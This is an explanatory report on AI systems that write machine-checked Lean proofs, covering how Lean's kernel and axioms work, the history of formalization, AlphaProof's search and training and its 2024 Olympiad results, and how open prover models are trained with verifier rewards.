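# AI systems that write formal proofs in Lean, from AlphaProof to the Riemann hypothesis

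## Formal proofs in Lean and what the computer checks

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A person or a program writes a mathematical proof as code, and a computer checks every step. Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the first release came out in June 2014, according to the Lean reference manual. He wanted a tool for checking software. Mathematicians adopted it and for about a decade used it mainly to check arguments that people had already found. Since 2024 AI systems have written Lean proofs of their own, first for olympiad problems and by late 2026 for famous open conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. Some of these proofs run to millions of lines that no person has read. Their value depends on what the computer checked, which a one-line theorem can illustrate.

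### Informal and formal proofs

Nearly all published mathematical proofs are informal, meaning they are written in ordinary mathematical prose for people to follow and check. The author leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof is a derivation in a formal language with every step explicit, so that a program can check it without understanding the subject.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* that when mathematicians call a theorem proved, they mean that they agree all the ideas are in place for a formal proof, which none of them intends to write out. That agreement rests on trust. Mathematicians cannot personally check every result they build on, so they rely on papers by people they know and on reputable journals, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes.

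Making every step of a proof explicit takes a lot of work. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was preparing Lean exercises for undergraduates when he found that he had to prove that 2 is not equal to 1 before he could use the fact. Science News' *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths* recounts this story from Kevin Hartnett's history of Lean. Mathematicians call the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of its informal original the de Bruijn factor.

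### A one-line theorem and its proof

The following example comes, with the names changed, from Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the language's tutorial.

```
theorem sandwich (A B : Prop) (a : A) (b : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A := by
  apply And.intro
  · exact a
  · apply And.intro
    · exact b
    · exact a
```

The first line, up to `:=`, is the formal statement, the code that specifies what is to be proved. `Prop` is Lean's word for propositions and `∧` means "and". In words, if A and B are propositions and we have a proof a of A and a proof b of B, then "A and B and A" holds. An informal proof would take half a sentence, since A and B are both given.

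Lean is based on the idea that a proposition is a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the proposition is an object of that type. The notation `a : A` can therefore mean that `a` is a proof of the proposition `A`. Proving a theorem means constructing an object of the right type.

The indented lines are tactics, commands that tell Lean how to carry out a step or a group of steps. At each point, the goal consists of the available facts and the statement still to be proved. The statement to prove at the start is `A ∧ B ∧ A`, which Lean reads as "A and (B and A)". The rule `And.intro` builds a proof of "X and Y" from proofs of X and Y, so applying it replaces the goal with two smaller ones, `A` and `B ∧ A`. The line `exact a` closes the first because `a` is a proof of `A`. A second use of `And.intro` splits the other goal into `B` and `A`, which the last two lines close.

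Lean's tactics have meanwhile assembled a proof term, the object that the statement called for. The current edition of Lean's *Tactics* prints the term for this example, which with the new names is:

```
fun A B a b => ⟨a, ⟨b, a⟩⟩
```

This function takes two propositions, A and B, and a proof of each. It returns a pair whose first element is the proof of A and whose second element is another pair, made up of the proof of B followed by the proof of A.

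The kernel is the small program that accepts or rejects a finished formal proof. It works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement. Here the first position must hold a proof of A, and it does. The second must hold a proof of "B and A", and it holds a pair of the right kind, so the kernel accepts the term. If someone had written b in the first position, the kernel would have rejected the term, because b proves B and nothing in the statement makes A and B the same.

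The kernel checks the proof term, not the tactics that produced it. A shorter, two-line script for the same theorem yields exactly the same proof term and so the same result. *What is the kernel?*, by ammkrn, explains that this design gives users a large and convenient system for writing proofs without requiring anyone to trust the code behind those conveniences, because a much smaller program can check the output. If the term has the right type, it doesn't matter whether a tactic contains a bug or a language model produced the script by guessing. This makes Lean especially useful to people who build AI systems that are often wrong.

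### Mathlib, sorry and the three axioms

Almost all serious Lean proofs build on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed. A new proof can cite any of them. Michael Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of which software generated automatically, from 770 contributors. Sixty people review new material, and 28 of them can accept it. Citing existing theorems saves work, while the definitions determine what a formal statement means. For example, a Lean theorem about prime numbers is a theorem about whatever the code defines as prime.

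Someone writing a proof can type `sorry` in place of any missing piece. Lean then prints a warning but treats the gap as filled, so that work can continue elsewhere. `sorry` relies on a special axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, so a finished proof must not depend on it. The editor shows a double check mark beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if an earlier result that the proof cites still contains a `sorry`. The Lean manual's guide to validating proofs therefore recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems.

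An axiom is a statement that Lean takes as given. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three beyond the basic logic, and Lean's *Axioms and Computation* explains them at length:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, so that one can replace the other anywhere.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once we agree to ignore the difference between them. If the relation is "same remainder on division by 7", then 4 and 11 become one element.
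- `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type that has one, with no method for finding it.

Together, Lean's three standard axioms yield the law of the excluded middle, by which every proposition either holds or fails. Logicians know that the three are consistent. Users can add their own axioms, but Lean cannot check that a new one is consistent with the rest. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual shows how a single bad axiom allows a one-line proof that 2 = 5. Anyone given an unfamiliar proof can run `#print axioms` to list the axioms it depends on, and any axiom beyond the standard three needs an explanation.

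### What acceptance establishes

When the kernel accepts a proof, it establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions used. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics with Terence Tao among its senior authors, defines the result in much the same way. Referees can spend months on a long informal proof and still miss a gap in the argument. The kernel rejects any formal proof with such a gap unless the kernel itself has a bug, a risk that independently written checkers reduce.

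The guarantee applies only to the statement as written in the code. If a definition is wrong or a condition is missing, the result can be a valid theorem about the wrong thing. According to the manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but "not whether it is the intended statement". A reader can check this for the sandwich theorem by looking at the first line, but checking a statement that depends on a long chain of library definitions requires knowing what each of them means.

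The kernel also doesn't check whether a proof is new, so it would accept one copied from a textbook. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of AI-assisted work on the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which the assessors had to separate contributions involving existing literature from other forms of progress. The kernel doesn't check whether a result is important either. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University who has edited the journal *Experimental Mathematics*, told the Simons Foundation that a journal asks whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, he observes, but that doesn't settle whether the result is interesting.

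A proof can also pass the check without teaching anyone anything. Tactic scripts are hard to read even when people write them, since each line is an instruction and the reader has to work out what the goal looks like afterwards. A reader can replay the five lines above in a minute, but nobody can do that with a million lines, and knowing that every line is sound doesn't show which ones contain the main idea. In this report, a proof is opaque if a machine has checked it but no person has followed it or can yet explain it.

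### Formalization before AI

Opaque proofs in this sense were not much of a worry while people did the formalizing, because they started from arguments they already had. Two of the best-known cases used proof assistants other than Lean. Specialists used a system now called Rocq to formalize the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The theorem's first proof had relied on a computer to go through the cases, which made some philosophers uncomfortable. The formalization of the Kepler conjecture used HOL Light and Isabelle. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which oranges are often stacked. Thomas Hales already had a proof and wanted to convince the world that it was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

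Mathematicians had various motives for formalizing work in Lean. Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot spent months writing many thousands of lines of code to formalize perfectoid spaces, a recent invention in arithmetic geometry, because they wanted to show that Lean could handle modern mathematical objects. Tao organized volunteers to formalize a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which he had obtained with Tim Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners, mostly to show that it could be done.

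Peter Scholze, of the University of Bonn, had the more personal reason that he was unsure of his own proof. He had worked it out within a week in July 2019, almost entirely in his head, and much of his new foundation for topology depended on the theorem. The argument had so many interacting parts that he could not tell how changing one would affect the others. In December 2020 he put the theorem to the Lean community as a public challenge, the Liquid Tensor Experiment. "I think this may be my most important theorem to date," he wrote, adding that he had better be sure it was correct. Commelin had asked for such a statement before committing to the project. He told Quanta Magazine, in *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, that he feared spending two years on the work only to hear that everyone already knew the theorem because Scholze had proved it.

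Commelin wrote the formal statement first, then split the proof into pieces and posted them on the community's discussion board, where people picked those that suited their expertise. Bhavik Mehta, then a graduate student, saw a request for a result called Gordan's lemma and spent a week on it. Scholze was available to answer questions. By the end of May 2021 the group had verified the part Scholze doubted most, and they finished the whole theorem on July 14, 2022, as the Lean community announced in *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022). The finished statement takes up only a few lines of code, but the project took a year and a half and seventeen people besides Commelin writing formal mathematics, partly because many of the objects used in those lines did not yet exist in Lean.

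Scholze's proof turned out to be right. After the first half of the formalization, he told Quanta Magazine that the experiment had drastically changed his impression of what proof assistants could do, and that he now saw "no real obstruction" to formalizing anything one liked. Labour remained an obstacle, however. *Why formalize mathematics?*, an essay from the mathematics department at Orsay, near Paris, argued that formalization took too much time, and that too little basic mathematics had been formalized, for journals to ask for it with every paper.

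Computers had been searching for proofs for decades. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic in 1956, and specialized provers later became powerful on restricted kinds of problems. The maintainers of Metamath, another formal library, accepted 23 shorter proofs of known theorems found by a language model called GPT-f. Jiang and colleagues recount this history. But the hard ideas in Lean proofs still normally came from people.

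That changed in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof found its own proofs for the problems it solved, and Lean checked them. The problems came from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and human experts first translated them into formal statements. AlphaProof worked on the problems outside geometry, while a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, worked on the geometry. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal.

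## How AlphaProof finds a proof, and what it did at the 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind announced the silver-medal result in July 2024 but only outlined how AlphaProof worked. Wieser (2024), a member of the team, posted the news on the Lean community's discussion board in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, but could not yet say what one step of the search was. The following April, Douglas (2025), in *Talk on AlphaProof*, shared a recording of a talk by the lead author, Thomas Hubert. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the full description in Nature that November, in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

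AlphaProof treats proving a theorem in Lean as a game for one player. A position is a goal, and a move is a tactic. The player wins when no goals remain. AlphaProof adapts the method of AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

### Suggesting and searching

AlphaProof's network is a language model with 3 billion parameters, according to Hubert and colleagues' supplement. For each goal, it generates candidate tactics, six at a time, with a probability for each, and estimates how many more tactics a proof of that goal will need.

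The network's suggestions matter more than they would in chess. A chess program can list the few dozen legal moves in a position, but a Lean tactic can contain any formula, so no program can list every possible tactic. The search can try only the tactics that the network writes. To familiarize the network with the language, the team first trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then trained it on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a goal with the tactic that a proof in the library applies to it.

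The network's first suggestion is often wrong, so AlphaProof explores many sequences of tactics with Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero also used. The theorem is the root of a tree, and every tactic that Lean can carry out leads to a new goal. Each simulation starts at the root and picks a tactic at each goal the search has already explored, until it reaches an unexplored one. The network evaluates that goal, and the search uses the estimate to revise the scores of the tactics that led there.

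Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, built an open prover modelled on AlphaProof and published the rule by which it picks tactics. In simplified notation, a tactic that the search has already tried gets this score:

```
score = γ^(n − 1) + c · P · √N / (1 + Nₐ)
```

In the first term, n is the estimated number of tactics needed to finish, counting this one, and γ is a number slightly below 1, set to 0.99 in AlphaProof. A tactic that finishes the proof therefore scores 1, one that starts a ten-step proof scores about 0.91, and one that starts a hundred-step proof scores about 0.37. In the second term, P is the probability the network assigned to the tactic, N is the number of visits to the goal, Nₐ is the number of times the search has tried this tactic there, and c sets the weight given to exploration. The second term is large for a tactic that has a high probability but has rarely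 been tried, and it shrinks as attempts accumulate. The search therefore relies mostly on the network's probabilities at first, and more and more on its own results as it continues.

The search can also return to a goal and get new tactics for it, but it seldom does. If we put AlphaProof's settings into Wang and colleagues' rule, a goal gets its second batch of tactics only after about 2,150 visits.

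A tactic can split one goal into several, which has no counterpart in games like chess. Suppose the goal is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. A tactic might replace it with two goals, to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 2 and that it is divisible by 3. At an ordinary goal, the search needs only one tactic that works, but it records a split as an "AND node", which counts as solved only when every goal under it is solved.

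The search must then give the pair a single value. Suppose the network estimates that proving divisibility by 2 will take two more tactics and proving divisibility by 3 will take five. In Wang and colleagues' version, the pair's value is that of its hardest unsolved goal, so it counts as five steps away rather than the total of seven. The search also favours the hardest goal when choosing what to work on next. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the longest branch determines when the whole proof is complete. This order also avoids wasted work, since a proof of divisibility by 2 is no use if the search can't prove divisibility by 3.

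Splitting a proof into separate goals works only if the goals are independent. If two goals share a quantity that the proof has not yet fixed, a value that suits one can make the other impossible to prove. Wang and colleagues' prover keeps such goals together.

### Eighty million statements, some of them wrong

AlphaZero could train without a library of games because every chess game starts from the same position. A prover has to start from a different formal statement for each theorem, and people had written far too few of these to train on. The team therefore fine-tuned Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate informal problems into Lean. They started with about one million problems, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The model produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature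 Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). That is about 80 per problem. The team had each problem translated in many different ways, according to Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving and summarized a talk by AlphaZero's David Silver in Wieser's thread.

Translation by an AI system, or autoformalization, makes mistakes, but most of them do little harm in training. Suppose the translator turns our made-up problem into the claim that n³ − n is always divisible by 12. This is false, because n = 2 gives 6, but AlphaProof can still prove in Lean that it is false and practice finding counterexamples. Or suppose the translator adds a condition, so that the statement covers only even n. That theorem is true and slightly easier than the original, and proving it is as good an exercise as any other. In both cases the training signal is correct, because the kernel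 checks the proof against the statement as written, and training doesn't require the statement to match the original problem.

The translations still had to resemble real problems. Lemmata, a blogger who closely read the system and its proofs, points out in *alphaproof and the imo* that randomly generated Lean statements would mostly be trivial. Hubert and colleagues tested their translator on fifty past Olympiad problems and fifty from the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. In a contest or in research, the translation must also match the original question, and a later section covers how people check that it does.

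### Learning from proofs and disproofs

During its main training, AlphaProof repeatedly picks a statement, searches for a proof, and learns from the proof if Lean accepts it. Since the statement may be false, AlphaProof tries to prove the negation instead in half of its attempts.

In the settings listed in Hubert and colleagues' supplement, a first attempt at a statement gets 250 simulations. Each failure raises the allowance by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000, which a statement reaches after 27 failures. The system also uses weights to decide how often to choose each statement. Statements it classes as "interesting" have a weight of 1, undecided ones 0.1, and fully proved ones 0.001, while disproved ones have a weight of zero and are dropped. Most of the computing time therefore goes to statements that the system has not yet mastered.

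Each successful proof yields pairs of a goal and a tactic that worked on it, and AlphaProof keeps up to 60 million of these pairs. Training on them makes the network more likely to suggest similar tactics for similar goals and improves its estimates of how many steps remain. The search then becomes more efficient and can prove harder statements, whose proofs are added to the training data. A tenth of the training data still comes from human proofs in Mathlib. Google DeepMind ran this loop for weeks before the Olympiad.

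Researchers disagreed from the start about whether the tree search contributes much to this loop. Stanislas Polu, co-creator of the earlier prover GPT-f, wrote in a post quoted in Wieser's thread that he had tried hard to get something out of tree search but had never convinced himself that it beat sampling proofs and retraining on the successful ones. Rute replied that earlier experiments at Meta had shown faster learning with tree search, but allowed that something better might exist. Many later prover models write out whole proofs at once.

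### Practising on variants of one problem

For the most difficult problems, Hubert and colleagues added a second round of learning, which they call test-time reinforcement learning. It takes place after the system has received the problem:

1. A language model generates variants of the formal statement, up to millions of them.
2. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the variants as well as the original problem.
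3. The network trains on the proofs it finds, and the system tries again what it has not yet solved.

The loop continues until AlphaProof solves the original problem or uses up its computing budget. Rute (2024) reports an interview in which Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind mentioned making variants by restricting a statement to even numbers, to rational numbers, or to numbers below some limit.

The problem about n³ − n is far too easy to need this treatment, but it shows what variants can contribute. The generator might produce these:

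- n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every even n.
- n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every n below 100.
- n³ − n is divisible by 3 for every n.
- n³ − n is divisible by 24 for every odd n.
- n³ − n is divisible by 12 for every n.

Suppose the network has rearranged the formula without making progress. It can prove the variant with n below 100 by checking each case, but that method can't prove the original, which covers infinitely many numbers. The last variant is false, as we saw. The third is more helpful, because on it the search finds a tactic that splits the problem by the remainder when n is divided by 3. In each of the three cases, one of n − 1, n and n + 1 is a multiple of 3, so their product, n³ − n, is too. Lean accepts the proof, and training makes the network more likely to split by remainders when a goal is about divisibility. On the original problem, it then suggests splitting by the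 remainder when n is divided by 6, which leaves six short calculations.

The system tries all the variants of the problem and keeps whatever it learns, so nobody has to pick out the useful ones beforehand. This takes a lot of computation, because the resulting network is specialized for a single problem and the next one needs a new round of training.

### The six problems of 2024

The 2024 Olympiad took place in Bath in July, with 609 contestants. They had two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 worked on the same six problems after people had translated them into formal language.

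| Problem | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof, 7 points |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof, 7 points |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2, 7 points |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof, 7 points |

Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions by the contest's rules. The total of 28 was one point below the threshold for gold, which 58 contestants reached. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that doesn't use Lean, solved its problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) reported that AlphaProof took more than 60 hours on some problems, and Google DeepMind put the longest at three days.

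Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all pairs". Lean can check only a definite claim, so the system needed candidate answers first. According to a passage of the paper quoted in Wieser's thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate hundreds of candidates, and the right answer was among them every time. Gowers says that easy counterexamples then eliminated many of them. AlphaProof's practice at disproving statements also helped with this step.

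Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same for all large enough n. Only a = b = 1 works. The key idea in AlphaProof's solution is to consider remainders on division by ab + 1. This number shares no factor with a or b, so by a theorem of Euler there is an exponent m for which aᵐ and bᵐ both leave remainder 1. If n is one less than a large multiple of m, then a(aⁿ + b) leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab, which is 0, so ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b. By the same argument it divides bⁿ + a, and hence the common divisor. Since that divisor doesn't change, ab + 1 must also divide aⁿ + b when n is a large multiple of m, where aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b. So ab + 1 divides b + 1, which is possible only if a = 1, and b = 1 follows in the same way.

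AlphaProof found the number ab + 1 and used it much as the official solutions do, though Lemmata notes that it worked in an odd order, first proving what would follow if ab + 1 divided the common divisor and only then proving that it does. The idea was almost within reach of other systems. When Lemmata gave it as a hint to o4-mini-high, a general language model from OpenAI, it produced a valid informal proof.

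Problem 6 was the hardest of the contest, and only five contestants solved it completely. It concerns functions f on the rational numbers that satisfy at least one of two given equations for every pair of numbers, and asks how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take. The answer is two. A human solver would prove general facts about f, such as that it never takes the same value twice. Lemmata could find no such facts in AlphaProof's proof, which applies the equations repeatedly and works through a very long list of cases. Lemmata calls this the "low road" and thinks the training is a likely cause, since it rewards any proof that Lean accepts, however tedious. A complete solution also needs an example of a function for which the sum takes two values. Google DeepMind quotes Gowers as saying that the program's ability to find "a non-obvious construction like this" went well beyond what he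 had thought possible.

AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. In Problem 5, a snail has to cross a grid with hidden monsters, and the task is to find how many attempts a good strategy needs. The problem requires hardly any mathematical knowledge, but people on the team reportedly took more than a day just to state it in Lean. The idea of a strategy is easy to understand but awkward to define formally. Myers later wrote Lean solutions to both problems. His solution to Problem 5 was longer than any earlier Olympiad solution in Mathlib's archive, and his solution to Problem 3 was longer still. So part of the difficulty lies in Lean and its library, and people face it too. Hubert said in his talk that the team thought AlphaProof might be close to an intermediate result on Problem 3 worth one point, and let it run for another day. That point would have raised the score to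 gold-medal level, but AlphaProof made no progress.

### Results on older problems

Six problems are a small sample. For the Nature paper, Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on formal versions of past Olympiad problems, using very different amounts of computation, measured in time on one TPU, Google's AI chip.

| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
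| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, with variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days, with variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

From the first row to the last, the compute budget grows 360,000-fold. The share of problems solved rises from 39% to 76% in number theory but stays at one in five in combinatorics. The failure on Problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics, therefore reflects a broader weakness in that subject.

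Of these figures, the increase from 12 TPU-hours to 50 TPU-days comes closest to testing whether learning from variants helps. Results improve by almost 15 percentage points in algebra and 9 in number theory. But the second budget is a hundred times the first, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the variants and how much from the extra computing.

On problems from PutnamBench, a collection drawn from the Putnam contest, AlphaProof, given the most compute, solved 66.7% in number theory, 64.3% in analysis and 61.5% in algebra. It did worse in linear algebra (38.9%) and geometry (35.0%). Before the paper came out, Lemmata noted that the best published result on PutnamBench was 1.5% and predicted that AlphaProof would do well. Lemmata also doubted that the other systems had spent days on each problem.

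### How mathematicians received it

On the day of the announcement, Kevin Buzzard asked, with a smile, whether one could claim a silver medal after taking three days over a problem, since the students would have solved far more in that time. Gowers agreed that the students would have scored higher with that much time, but he called the result "well beyond what automatic theorem provers could do before" and expected solving times to fall. Heather Macbeth, who also works with Lean, asked whether people had supplied the answers to the "find all" problems. Buzzard replied that they had not, and that if they had, he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds".

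The Lean code caused the most amusement. Floris van Doorn found the proofs "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". The solution to Problem 2 starts with a proof by induction on the number 12, written as (10)+2. The whole argument is in the base case, and the induction step is trivial. Elsewhere AlphaProof writes `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))` where a person would write `u (-a)`. The proofs that Hubert and colleagues print in the supplement are similar. One of them calculates an integral and includes a case in which there are no real numbers.

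Readers of Wieser's thread offered several explanations for the pointless steps. Kevin Lacker compared them to the moves of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which would play almost at random once a win was assured. Myers wondered whether the steps gave the network extra time to compute its next real step, as filler words sometimes do for language models. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, thought they showed that the system's skill came less from "Gemini reading human proofs" than from "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean".

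Later experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest a reason for another feature of the style, the very long tactics with other proofs nested inside them. As their own prover learned, it used fewer tactics per proof and did more within each. Every tactic counts as one step, however much it does, so this kind of training favours doing more in each tactic.

A correct proof can still be hard to use if its code is ugly. Google DeepMind had Lean experts add explanatory comments to the 2024 solutions, but the versions in Nature leave them out to save space. When Timothy Chow pasted one of the paper's Putnam proofs into a current version of Lean in November 2025, it failed because the developers had since changed one of the tactics. The proof still works in the version that AlphaProof used. Someone who understood the argument could easily repair it, but a reader who can't follow it has little to go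 on. In 2024, Morrison already found it "a little worrying" that mathematicians and future AI systems might not be able to understand each other.

Morrison also saw a use for proofs that nobody understands. Mathematicians often think of a smaller statement that would help with a bigger problem, without knowing whether it is true. If a machine could sometimes confirm such a statement, they would know whether to continue in that direction, even if the proof were unreadable. Luigi Massacci objected that few mathematicians have Google's computers, and that an answer is not much help if it arrives after they have retired.

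Opinions differed more widely on how useful such systems would be for research. Gowers told the New York Times that a useful research tool could not be far away. Buzzard disagreed. He argued that a small, well-defined list of techniques is enough for all Olympiad problems, whereas the conjectures in his own field needed definitions that Lean did not yet have. He admitted that no test would satisfy him. If a problem was already solved, the solution might have been in the machine's training data. The obvious unsolved problem was the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement was in Mathlib, "but everyone knows this is ridiculous," he wrote.

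The paper's publication in November 2025 brought a second round of comment. Nature published a News and Views article alongside it, *Mathematicians put AI model AlphaProof to the test*, and mentioned in its press release that the authors saw limitations with other kinds of difficult problems. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) collected the views of five researchers. Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of AI research in Spain, called the result excellent but pointed to the human expertise and enormous computing power behind it. He saw no sign that such systems would manage advanced research even in the medium term. Marta Macho-Stadler, a mathematician at the University of the Basque Country, said hard problems take creativity, which she regards as a human capacity. Clara Grima of the University of Seville concluded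 instead that AlphaProof had shown a machine could achieve ingenuity.

By then AlphaProof was no longer the leading system at the Olympiad. Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's general model, had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 contest with informal proofs, which human judges have to read to check. Several other models have since done the same, according to MiniMax's *MaxProof*. Google DeepMind kept using Lean for research problems in AlphaProof's successor, AlphaProof Nexus, and other groups set out to build formal provers that did not need Google's resources.

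## Open prover models and how they are trained

A prover model is a language model trained to write formal proofs. The models in this section are open, so anyone can download their weights (the numbers learned in training) and run or retrain them. The best known in 2025 were the DeepSeek-Prover series from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Kimina-Prover from Project Numina and Moonshot AI, and Goedel-Prover from a group centred on Princeton. Their developers adopted much of AlphaProof's approach, translating informal problems into Lean and training on the proofs that Lean accepts. Unlike AlphaProof, most of these models don't search one tactic at a time.

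### One tactic or a whole proof

A prover that works tactic by tactic, like AlphaProof, receives each new goal from Lean and can go back a step after a mistake. A whole-proof model receives only the theorem and writes the complete script before Lean checks it. It has to predict every intermediate goal, and one wrong line makes the proof fail. If a proof needs 20 tactics and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole script works only 36% of the time.

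Most open models write whole proofs. One reason, given by Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, is that search takes a lot of computation, because the model must evaluate and check many partial proofs. General language models also write their prose solutions from start to finish, so developers could reuse the training methods built for them. In particular, the model can reason about the problem in ordinary language before it writes any Lean.

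*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares published results for tree search and whole-proof generation on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems, mostly from school competitions, half of them for testing. BFS-Prover, a tree-search model with 7 billion parameters, solved 70.8% of the test problems using up to about 2.5 million tactics on each. A Kimina-Prover model of the same size also solved 70.8%, with 1,024 whole-proof attempts per problem. A tactic is far shorter than a proof with its reasoning, so these figures don't show which model used less computation. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 75.6%, more than any tree search in the comparison, with just 32 whole-proof attempts per problem.

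### Collecting proofs that Lean accepts

Like AlphaProof, these models train largely on machine-translated statements, many of them faulty. People checked a sample of the unsolved problems in Goedel-Pset-v1, an earlier collection, and found that over 80% were wrongly formalized. A prover can waste a lot of computing on such statements. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a better translator, starting from 50,000 translations by Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model. They kept a translation only if it compiled in Lean and a language model judged it faithful to the original. On 300 competition problems, the new translator produced translations that passed both tests for 228, compared with 161 for Kimina's translator.

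The next stage is expert iteration, which repeats three steps:

1. The current model attempts each statement many times.
2. Lean checks the attempts, and the developers keep those it accepts.
3. The developers train the model on the accepted proofs, and the improved model tries the statements that are still unsolved.

Expert iteration trains a model on its own correct proofs, so even one success in a thousand attempts at a theorem gives it an example for the next round of training. The first Goedel-Prover relied on this method and solved 57.6% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem. But expert iteration discards failed attempts, which make up most of a model's output on hard problems.

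### Rewards of 1 and 0

Reinforcement learning uses the failures too. Each proof gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. Ren and colleagues use a method called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same theorem. Suppose a model writes 8 proofs and 2 succeed:

```
mean reward         = 2/8                   = 0.25
standard deviation  = √(0.25 × 0.75)        ≈ 0.433
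accepted proof      : (1 − 0.25) / 0.433    ≈ +1.73
rejected proof      : (0 − 0.25) / 0.433    ≈ −0.58
```

The last two numbers are called advantages. Training makes the text of the accepted proofs more likely and that of the rejected proofs less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Rarer successes get larger advantages. If only one of the 8 proofs had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, and if seven had succeeded, each of the seven would have got +0.38. PPO, an older method, needs a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each theorem. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

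If all 8 attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the theorem. The same happens if all 8 succeed. (The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so programs typically add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) If the model proves a theorem 2% of the time, all 8 attempts fail in 85% of cases.

Developers therefore choose the problems carefully. Ren and colleagues included only difficult problems that the model could already sometimes solve, and at each step they sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 problems. Lin and colleagues used problems that the model solved at least once but no more than 75% of the time. They also dropped GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Without it, the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

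Developers also choose how far training may move the model from its starting point. Kimina-Prover's training penalizes large changes to keep learning stable, according to *GDEPO* (2026), a paper on a related method. Lin and colleagues removed that penalty to encourage exploration.

None of this helps with a theorem that the model never proves. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), which describes another open model trained with feedback from Lean, suggests adding hints, such as part of a proof, to these problems. Several of the advances described below also turn problems that the model can't solve into ones it can sometimes solve.

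### Counting attempts with pass@k

Whole-proof models usually get several attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which Lean accepts at least one of k complete proofs. If a model has a chance p of proving a theorem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

A prover's score is hard to interpret without its sampling budget, the number of attempts it gets at each theorem. If a model proves a theorem in 2% of attempts, its chance of proving it at least once in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. If it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts on average, the chance is 0.3% with 32 attempts and 56% with 8,192.

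Benchmark scores rise much more slowly with extra attempts than the formula would suggest for a single problem. The largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model solves 61.9% of miniF2F with one attempt per problem, 82.4% with 32 and 88.9% with 8,192. If it had a 61.9% chance on every problem, it would solve practically all of them within ten attempts. Its score rises more slowly because some problems are easy for it and others are almost impossible.

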